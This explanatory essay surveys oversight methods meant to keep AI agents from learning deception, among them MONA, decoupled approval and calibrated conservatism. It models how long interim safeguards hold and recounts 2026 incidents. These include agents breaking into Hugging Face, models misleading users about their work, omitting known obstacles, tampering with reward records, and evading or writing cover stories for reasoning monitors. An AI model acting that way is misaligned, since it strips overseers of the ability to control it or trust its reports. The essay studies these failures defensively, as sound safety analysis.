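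Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can rarely push one box into a hole has little chance to cheat with two. Most of the settings were also run only once. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether learned approval is safe, but it suggests that the original result depended heavily on exact forecasts, which no real overseer can supply.

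### The moves nobody would have approved

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have given it a low score, so the DeepMind researchers think an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move.

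A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer. If the approval for each step equals the result an expert would get by taking over from that point, the agent does at least as well as the expert in the long run, because choosing the best-rated step each time improves on what the expert would have done. A perfect imitator can only match the expert, like the imitating driver who brakes as late as a person. If the overseer's forecasts were perfect, the agent would be too, so the performance lost by using MONA depends on how far the overseer's foresight falls short of what is actually best.

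Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often unforeseen strategies are good and how much harm the bad ones do. If a good one gains a company $1 million and a bad one loses it $20 million, the company should allow unforeseen strategies only if more than 95% are good. AlphaGo's unforeseen strategies were safe to allow because Go defines winning exactly, so a strategy that wins can't be a cheat. When the reward only approximates what people want, a surprising strategy that scores very highly is more likely to have exploited a fault in the reward.

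The loss is also hard to measure. A company can study a puzzling plan that its overseer rejects, but under MONA the agent has no reason to propose such a plan. The researchers therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually notice and correct cheating. They wanted the method ready for systems whose cheating people can't detect, or for cases where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable.

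Overseers can reduce the disadvantage by forecasting more carefully. Because the approvals are for training, overseers can spend weeks on a single one. An agent could also explain why a step is a good idea before the overseers rate it, but this gives it another way to mislead them.

### What a short-sighted agent can still do

MONA doesn't address deception within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that just listed the right answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They argue that cheating confined to one step is easier to notice, and that over ten steps an agent has far more ways to mislead people and can reach situations they don't understand at all.

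The size of a step therefore matters a lot. The researchers recommend making each step as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate, but small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. A step might be an afternoon's work for a weak agent but a single message for a very capable one, and nobody knows how small the very capable agent's steps would need to be.

Filan also raised an objection from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wrote about short-sighted training in 2020. An overseer forecasts by imagining what will happen, and can get it wrong. Say an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph, pictures a bestseller and approves it. The finished book would be propaganda in favour of AI, but the overseer either doesn't realise this or has come to like it. The overseer has then rewarded the first step of a harmful long-term plan, even though the training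 covered only the first paragraph.

MONA does not protect against an overseer's forecast that is wrong from the start. But each later paragraph has to win approval too, so the plan continues only while the overseer keeps misjudging it. Under ordinary RL, good sales at the end could make up for a hundred paragraphs that the overseer disliked.

Removing the incentive to cheat also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take a step that looks good for other reasons but happens to make a cheat possible, then exploit it in the next step. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for cheats. A model may also have a tendency to cheat from earlier training, which MONA doesn't necessarily remove.

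### Approval for an action the agent didn't take

Some deception bypasses the overseer's judgement, because an agent that can alter the record of its ratings doesn't have to persuade anyone. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* proposes a remedy that doesn't require a person to rate every action before the agent takes it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy for choosing actions. It takes one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses only the rating of the action it asked about.

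Suppose an office assistant can either work, which its user would rate 0.8, or tamper with the record, which the user would rate 0.1 but which adds 5 to the next rating. If the user rates the action the assistant takes, working gets 0.8 and tampering gets 5.1, so training teaches it to tamper. Now suppose the action it takes and the action the user rates are drawn separately, and the assistant currently tampers a fifth of the time. Tampering then adds an average of 1 to the rating of either action, so working averages 1.8 and tampering averages 1.1. Working is still ahead by 0.7, as it would be if the record were never tampered with, so the assistant gradually stops tampering even though its user never found out about it.

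The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that the overseer rates actions accurately, taking long-term effects into account. This may be harder than usual because the overseer must imagine the results of an action that never happened. The second is that tampering raises all ratings by the same amount. The researchers think this second assumption is too strong for many real settings, and the clearest exception is an action that raises its own ratings. For example, an assistant that persuades its user to enjoy being manipulated would still get higher ratings for manipulation.

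They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. A program that knew the true value of each action played the overseer. The table gives the results for one of the two learning methods they tried.

| Training | Games with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
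| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval for a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted training on approval, an idea that MONA later developed. An agent trained that way didn't seek out the blocks, but it used them when it found them. Drawing the actions separately removed that incentive too. With the other learning method, tampering fell from 26% to 12%.

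The researchers also trained a standard agent against a detector that penalised tampering. The detector ended 98% of games early when tested on an agent it hadn't seen. The agent trained against it tampered in 84% of games and escaped detection in 46%. *MONA* compares this kind of training to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

### A second reader for the overseer

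Neither MONA nor decoupled approval makes the overseer harder to fool. An AI assistant might help by reading the plan first and pointing out possible faults for the overseer to check. The assistant can be the agent itself, as in Christiano's amplification, or an opponent that argues against the plan, as in debate. This method assumes that the assistant notices faults people would miss, and that people can confirm a fault more easily than they can find one.

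Suppose the overseer who approves 30% of bad work has an assistant that points out the fault in 80% of the bad work the overseer would have approved. If the overseer accepts 90% of these criticisms, the share of bad work approved falls to 8.4%. But if the assistant tends to miss the same faults as the overseer and points out only 20% of them, the share falls only to 24.6%. Further training makes this worse if it rewards work that gets past both, because the remaining faults will be those that neither can see.

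The evidence from people is not encouraging so far. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment judged GPT-4's answers no better when they had its suggestions about what to check. GPT-4 produced both the answers and the suggestions, the arrangement most likely to lead to shared blind spots. Anthropic's automated check, which made its own decisions, caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did. An AI reviewer with the power to refuse may be more useful than one that advises a hurried person, but someone then has to know how far to trust the AI as an overseer.

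### Letting the agent decide when to ask

Overseers could examine each plan more carefully if agents brought them fewer. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an arrangement in which the agent does not have to ask about every action. A fixed, already trained system proposes each action. The agent then chooses whether to go ahead or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee.

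The main guarantee is that if the agent does better by going ahead than by asking, the person does no worse. This requires the two to share an interest, in the sense that whenever one of them alone changes behaviour, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as a single quantity common to both. The person must also gain nothing merely from being asked. Under these conditions, if going ahead benefits the agent, the common quantity has risen, so the person's payoff rises by the same amount, plus whatever they save by not being asked.

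The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, which makes the guarantee true almost by definition. In one experiment, both lost 50 points for a dangerous action, 0.1 when the agent asked and another 0.1 when the person oversaw. If oversight always prevents the danger, asking is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.4%, because the 0.2 points lost to asking and overseeing are 0.4% of 50. A weaker guarantee holds if the players' rewards differ by a limited amount. If that limit is 3 points, the person is sure to benefit only if the agent gains more than 6 by going ahead.

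This experiment used a grid in which patches of lava appeared after the system had learned its route. The simulated person could recognise lava but did not know where the system was going, and corrected it by picking a safe move at random. As the system and the person learned, dangerous moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the person ended up intervening in 28.2% of steps.

The researchers also used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant acts on vague instructions, such as placing a trade without knowing the amount. One language model played the assistant and another played the person. On scenarios they hadn't trained on, the assistant asked 99.4% of the time when a step was risky and 3.9% of the time when it was safe. The model playing the person chose to oversee at nearly the same moments.

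These results are good, but they depend on someone having already labeled which steps were risky and how much harm they could do. Both players also learned from the same penalties, and no human took part. The agent is cooperative by design, and one with an aim of its own could go ahead without asking whenever asking would interfere with that aim. The method is better suited to preventing the kind of prompt fatigue that Anthropic found among its testers than to stopping deception.

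### Caution that adjusts itself

In a later paper, the same researchers dropped the assumption that the agent cooperates. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have an agent propose several actions, one of which must be a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score every proposal. Each action receives a penalty, Δ, which is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

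U − λΔ,

where U is how highly the agent rates the action and λ is the current level of caution. Afterwards it updates the level of caution:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α).

The loss, ℓ, is 1 if the action turned out harmful and 0 otherwise. The target rate of harm is α, and η sets how fast caution changes.

Suppose the agent rates an ambitious action at 0.9 and the fallback at 0.3, the ambitious action has a penalty of 2, and caution, λ, is 0.2. The ambitious action then scores 0.5, so the system chooses it. If it proves harmful, and η is 0.3 and α is 5%, caution rises by 0.285 to 0.485. The ambitious action now scores −0.07, so the system uses the fallback. Each harmless action lowers caution by 0.015, and after 13 of them the system chooses the ambitious action again. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset the rise in caution from one harmful action, which is how the method holds harm to about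 one action in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as the number of actions grows, even if an opponent chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the fallback never does harm, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, and that someone observes the harm, possibly with some noise or delay.

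The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, using a different amount of effort for each, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each solution after seeing only four randomly chosen files from the project. The solution written with the least effort was the fallback.

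| Method | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always use the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to each target, but this is weak evidence that the reviewers were good at spotting the flaws, because a system with useless reviewers would also reach its target by switching to the fallback after every harmful result. A fairer test is to compare the method with choosing at random. Using the most thorough solution for a random 9.1% of problems and the fallback for the rest would also put the rate of planted flaws at 5%, and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. With the reviewers, the method solved 14.3%, or roughly two more problems out of 300. An advantage of the method is that nobody has to know in advance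 how often the agent is malicious.

It did better in a text adventure game, where a second copy of the agent's model judged which choices were unethical. With a target of 15%, the share of unethical choices fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight.

For deception, the assumption that someone observes the harm matters most. In the software experiment, the researchers knew about every flaw because they had asked for it. If overseers discover only half of the harmful actions, the method will hold the discovered ones to 5% and let the true rate reach 10%. A successful deception also counts as a harmless action, so it makes the system less cautious. Overman and Bayati add that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Becoming more careful after a disaster does not help if the first disaster is permanent.

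### Which condition each method removes

Learned deception depends on three conditions. Some bad work can fool the overseer, undeserved approval is rewarded, and the agent finds out what gets rewarded. The methods act on different conditions, and none of them completely removes any condition.

| Method | Condition it acts on | Deception that remains |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | The agent finds what works, for deception over several steps | Deception within one step |
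| Decoupled approval | Training rewards undeserved approval, if the agent got it by altering the record | Plans that mislead the overseer |
| AI assistants | Bad work can fool the overseer | Faults that neither the overseer nor the assistant recognises |
| Oversight Game | Training rewards undeserved approval, if the reward depends on actual harm | Harm that nobody labels, and agents that choose not to ask |
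| Calibrated conservatism | None, but it limits how often harmful work gets through | Harm that nobody discovers |

Under MONA, training still rewards approval that the agent doesn't deserve, and the overseer is as easy to fool as before. But when a deception needs preparation, the preparation earns no credit for the later reward, so training doesn't lead the agent to such deceptions. The Oversight Game's entry depends on how its designers set the reward. In the experiments, both players lost points for dangerous actions whether or not the overseer noticed them, so fooling the overseer gained the agent nothing. If the penalty depended on what the overseer noticed, the incentive to deceive would return.

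MONA and AI assistants complement each other best, because MONA is meant to confine deception to a single step and an assistant then only has to help the overseer judge that step. The DeepMind researchers recommend combining MONA with methods that strengthen the overseer, but none of these experiments tested the two together. An agent under both would still have a reason to look for a single step whose fault neither the overseer nor the assistant can recognise.

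## How long can interim safeguards hold?

Advance approval works only while overseers can recognise the plans they should refuse, and more capable agents write plans that are harder to judge. An interim safeguard can still be worth having, even if everyone expects it to fail eventually, because it limits harm until then, shows people how agents go wrong, and gives researchers time to find something better.

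### The case for temporary measures

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) argued for what he called transitional AI safety. He deliberately assumed a bad situation in which AI can rapidly improve itself, nobody can see what the resulting systems know or how they work, competition ensures that people use them widely, and no full solution is ready. Even then, he argued, temporary measures would give people more time to study long-term control and let them experiment with a technology that may surprise them. Such measures might also let people use superintelligent problem-solving to work out how to manage superintelligence.

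Drexler's own proposal was to withhold knowledge from AI systems, which would leave them poorly equipped to plot against people. Developers would have an AI system build the most compact system that can still learn as well as the original. Vocabulary, facts about the world and plans for acting in it all take up space, so the compact learner would lack them. Developers would then teach it only what a job requires. A system that designs aircraft, for example, would not be taught about governments or bank accounts. After each job, developers would restart the system from a saved copy so that it didn't accumulate knowledge.

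Drexler acknowledged that it can be extremely hard to judge how much a system could infer from ordinary knowledge about the world, and that several specialist systems that are each safe might be risky together. He also assumed that developers would act before their systems were dangerous enough to resist. Developers have since mostly built general models with broad knowledge and then connected them to other software, so his argument for temporary measures has held up better than the measure he proposed.

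Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that developers could introduce quickly when needed. They therefore prefer measures that fit into existing training methods, even if imperfect, to methods with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time. If training fails to produce an aligned model, the second line of defence is to treat the model like an untrusted employee, by monitoring it and restricting what it can access.

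Shah and colleagues' plan covers the next several increases in scale and leaves anything beyond them for later. They don't expect it to work for arbitrarily capable systems. The plan relies on capability growing without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow, but that growth doesn't have to be slow. If AI speeds up AI research, several increases in scale could come within a few months.

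### A model of the margin

A simple invented model shows how long such a safeguard might last. Suppose overseers can reliably judge tasks that would take a skilled human up to 8 hours, and agents can handle tasks that would take up to 2. The oversight margin is the first limit divided by the second, so it starts at 4. Once it falls below 1, agents can do work that their overseers can't reliably judge.

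Now suppose the agents' reach doubles every 4 months and the overseers' every 6. After t months,

margin = 4 × 2^(t/6) / 2^(t/4) = 4 × 2^(−t/12).

The margin halves every year and reaches 1 after 24 months, so the overseers lose their lead even though they become 16 times better. Both sides can then manage tasks of 128 hours, or about three working weeks.

If every developer halts capability work for the first 6 months while oversight research continues, the overseers' reach doubles to 16 hours and the agents' reach stays at 2 hours. The margin rises to 8, then takes 36 months to fall to 1. The safeguard therefore lasts 42 months, which is 18 months longer than it would without the halt.

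With these doubling times, each month of halt adds three months before the margin reaches 1. The halt can come at any time before then. An early halt keeps the margin wider in the meantime, but a later one lets researchers study agents closer to those they are worried about.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Margin reaches 1 without a halt | Margin reaches 1 with a 6-month halt |
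|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 42 months |
| Agents' reach doubles every 89 days | 11 months | 23 months |
| Agents' reach doubles every 7 months | Never | Never |
| Overseers' reach doubles every 5 months | 40 months | 70 months |
| Overseers' reach doubles every 8 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| Margin starts at 2 | 12 months | 30 months |
| Oversight research stops during the halt | 24 months | 30 months |
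| Agents catch up fully when the halt ends | 24 months | 24 months |

How long safeguards can hold depends most on the difference between the growth rates of agents' and overseers' abilities. METR's estimates of the doubling time for agents' time horizons range from 89 days to about seven months, which is enough to change the answer from safeguards failing in 11 months to never failing. Nobody has measured the overseers' doubling time or the margin people have over agents today.

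The halt is valuable only if oversight research can continue without new models and developers don't make up the lost time afterwards. Both conditions are doubtful. If people rely on newer AI systems to oversee older ones, halting the new systems slows oversight too. During a halt in training, factories keep making chips and engineers keep having ideas, so developers may make up some of the lost time when they resume. If they make up half of it, the 6-month halt gains 9 months instead of 18.

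The model also assumes that a plan is equally hard to judge no matter who writes it. If an agent's attempt to mislead makes its plan twice as hard to judge, the margin for that plan starts at 2 and runs out a year sooner.

Overseers could keep the margin from falling below 1 by assigning only work that they can judge. But under the original assumptions, agents could handle tasks twice as hard as the permitted ones after three years, and four times as hard after four. Developers' incentive to skimp on oversight would grow every year, and an agent with that much unused ability might be hard to confine to easy work.

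### Approval, limited release, pauses and safety cases

Advance approval lets people stop a bad action only if the agent submits it for approval and they can still recognise it as bad. It does not change the gap between AI's capability and people's control of it.

Limited release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses. Limiting release does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company that made it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, addresses this risk by requiring adequate safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Models at its "High" level need adequate safeguards before release.

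A pause can widen the margin, as the halt does in the model, but only if people use the time to improve oversight. A company that spends the pause fixing its network may prevent an escape without getting better at judging plans.

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that such arguments are already common in aviation and nuclear power. In sketches of safety cases for AI, Anthropic said it is probably infeasible to guarantee real-world safety mathematically. Its researchers aimed for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that sets an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

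A safety case states the assumptions that must remain true for a safeguard to work, so people can use it to judge when to stop relying on that safeguard. Approving individual plans provides no such warning. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. That argument no longer holds once a new model has the ability. The developer then needs a different argument, perhaps that reviewers would catch any harmful plan, and must test the reviewers to support it.

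A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If a safety case needs four independent claims to all be true, and each has a 95% chance, the case has only an 81% chance of holding.

### From Hugging Face to the September pause

Before 2026, companies had promised to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared before they had suitable protections, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

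In July, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while running a cybersecurity test. The agents didn't ask for approval, and at least one of the models was unreleased, so withholding it from release didn't prevent the break-in. The main safeguard was isolating the agents from the outside world. OpenAI later concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

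OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it did smaller experiments and looked for more evidence of alignment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so.

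A second pause followed on 20 September, after a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

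If every developer had halted for those 11 days and used them to improve oversight, the safeguard would have lasted another 33 days under the margin model. Only one company stopped, and it worked mostly on security, though its repairs may still have prevented a serious incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

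### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, before its planned October release. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs by itself, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on without checking with them, even using outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model respecting its limits and persisting when a task gets hard, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

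Both faults would undermine advance approval, which depends on the agent stopping to ask and then reporting its work truthfully. This case is the clearest example in the 2026 record of a safeguard working as intended, since testers found the problem and the company gave up a release over it.

About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It is OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement.

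The blogger expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time. From the similar alignment scores, the blogger concludes that OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI also reported applying its strongest safeguards yet. But the reports on unfinished work got worse between two public releases, and people rely on those reports when they approve an agent's next step.

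### Proposals to slow down

Two months after the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Both passages appear in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a partisan article that mocks the warnings it quotes. In the margin model, slowing the pace means lengthening the agents' doubling time. If it rose from 4 months to 5 and the overseers' stayed at 6, the margin would last 60 months instead of 24, longer than it would with the 6-month halt.

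On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL training run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and conceded that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

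This moves the safety case earlier than usual. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A training run has no finished system to examine, so its safety case has to predict how the model will behave after training. But a case prepared only for release would have come too late for the July and September incidents, which both happened before release.

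By December, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers training, internal use and release. According to IT之家's summary, the company is still introducing the safety-case process and accepts that asking for more evidence of alignment during training will slow its releases.

OpenAI has also let outsiders check some of its claims. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some internal models, data and staff. Apollo will examine four claims about whether the models could secretly work against their developers: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

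Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the pilot doesn't meet that pledge. Apollo's team is six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

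### Where companies and governments stood in December

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had stopped training or releasing models altogether. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders wanted training to end. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how representative they are.

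Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. The company has therefore slowed down voluntarily even after dropping its pledge to pause. But without the pledge, outsiders can't tell in advance what would make it slow down again.

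InfoCom also describes the latest proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for common limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as trust in safety methods grows, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. Their proposal would in effect set a minimum for the oversight margin.

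The proposal lacks a good way to measure the margin, however. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while staying under the limit, unless the other tests detected the gains. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Nor is it a commitment to stop, a point that Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) makes about Pachocki's earlier version.

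Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of development a few hours before OpenAI's post. In the meantime, the White House was relying on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI says its outside assessments support its commitments under that accord. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that Representative Greg Casar asked to hear directly from the worried employees and that Senator Brian Schatz objected to leaving the matter until next year.

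### Objections to buying time

Rivals may gain if one company slows down alone. Suppose a company with a four-month lead halts for six months. A rival catches up after four months and continues, so the world's most capable agents stop improving for only four months. The company that paused is then two months behind, and the rival may be less careful. Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, though OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards more protective, as *openai says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported.

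Both companies now ask for common limits, but these remove the disadvantage of holding back alone only if companies can verify that the others obey them. OpenAI said of its own pause that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Short pauses to fix a specific fault need less agreement, because a company with a serious security problem has its own reasons to fix it.

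Approval can also create false confidence. Suppose reviewers stop 14% of harmful actions, about the rate among the 1,053 testers who saw a planted command. If a company gives agents 30% more risky work because it has an approval screen, 112 harmful actions will happen for every 100 that would have happened without approval. An increase of about 16% is enough to cancel the benefit. The company should base the amount of risky work it hands over on its reviewers' measured performance, and treat an untested reviewer as no protection.

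Most of the temporary measures of 2026 ended too soon, since Anthropic dropped its pledge and OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks. The fear that temporary measures will become permanent is more reasonable for limited release. Mills reports that some people want the most capable models to stay inside the leading companies, which could sell products built on them. Those companies would then keep abilities that nobody else had, with no obvious date for sharing them. Anthropic's reply to the idea was that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A restriction is less likely to outlast its purpose if whoever imposes it writes down beforehand what evidence would end it and who outside the company will judge that evidence.

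Delay also withholds benefits. Drexler thought advanced AI could greatly increase scientific knowledge, wealth and health, and considered it unwise to assume that people would leave it unused. Suppose a six-month halt delays medicines that would save 10,000 lives a month. The halt would then lead to 60,000 deaths. Counting deaths alone, it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by more than 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks the halt will only postpone the disaster by six months should oppose it.

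Developers can reduce this drawback by sharing results instead of models. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that he had produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, said they had formally verified it. Mathematicians can use such a proof without access to the model. Sharing results works much less well for medicines or business plans, because no computer can check them in the same way.

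### Signs that a safeguard has expired

The clearest sign that plan approval has stopped working is that reviewers cannot explain the plans they approved. A database engineer who approves a migration should be able to say, without asking the agent, which records will move, what could destroy them and how to restore them. If reviewers often fail such questions, their approvals no longer provide any control over that kind of work. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would detect this, and a company could run a small version by questioning a few reviewers each week.

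Falling detection rates are a more measurable sign that oversight is weakening. Suppose overseers catch 60 of 100 faults planted in one model's plans, but only 40 of 100 similar faults in its successor's. That drop is too large to put down to chance, and the successor shouldn't inherit the earlier model's permissions. A change in how often reviewers reject plans is much weaker evidence.

Tests also lose value once models recognise them. OpenAI acknowledged in December that good results on fixed tests don't guarantee good behaviour in use, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report. OpenAI also found that models that did more "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the evaluation itself, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so those tests understated how often the models obeyed. People who rely on a test that models recognise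 therefore can't tell whether it makes them look safer or less safe than they are. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. If the results of these methods increasingly disagreed, that would be a reason to distrust the fixed tests.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning stop being reliable if the reasoning no longer matches what the model does. Mills's sources describe internal models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitor. GPT-6.2 Astra's better evasion in some tests is a similar warning sign, though monitors that see both reasoning and actions can apparently still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

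How people learn about failures also matters. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to begin a broad review of past activity, after which it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If an incident is discovered only through such a review or a victim's complaint, the safeguard neither prevented it nor reported it at the time. A company could record the delay between each incident and its discovery, and treat a rising delay as a failure even if the number of known incidents falls.

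Stopping an agent can also become too slow. OpenAI's new control room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家. If a monitor takes two minutes to raise the alarm and a person takes another minute to act, the agent could keep working for more than three and a half minutes after something goes wrong. That is fast enough to interrupt a week-long research job, but an agent can delete a database in far less time.

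A safeguard will usually stop working for some tasks before others. Reviewers may still understand a 40-line code change long after they have stopped understanding a plan for a new training run. When signs of failure appear for one kind of work, overseers can withdraw permission for that work and keep approving the rest. They should restore permission only after reviewers have passed a new test on the agents then in use, since a test on last year's agents would overstate how well reviewers can oversee the current ones.
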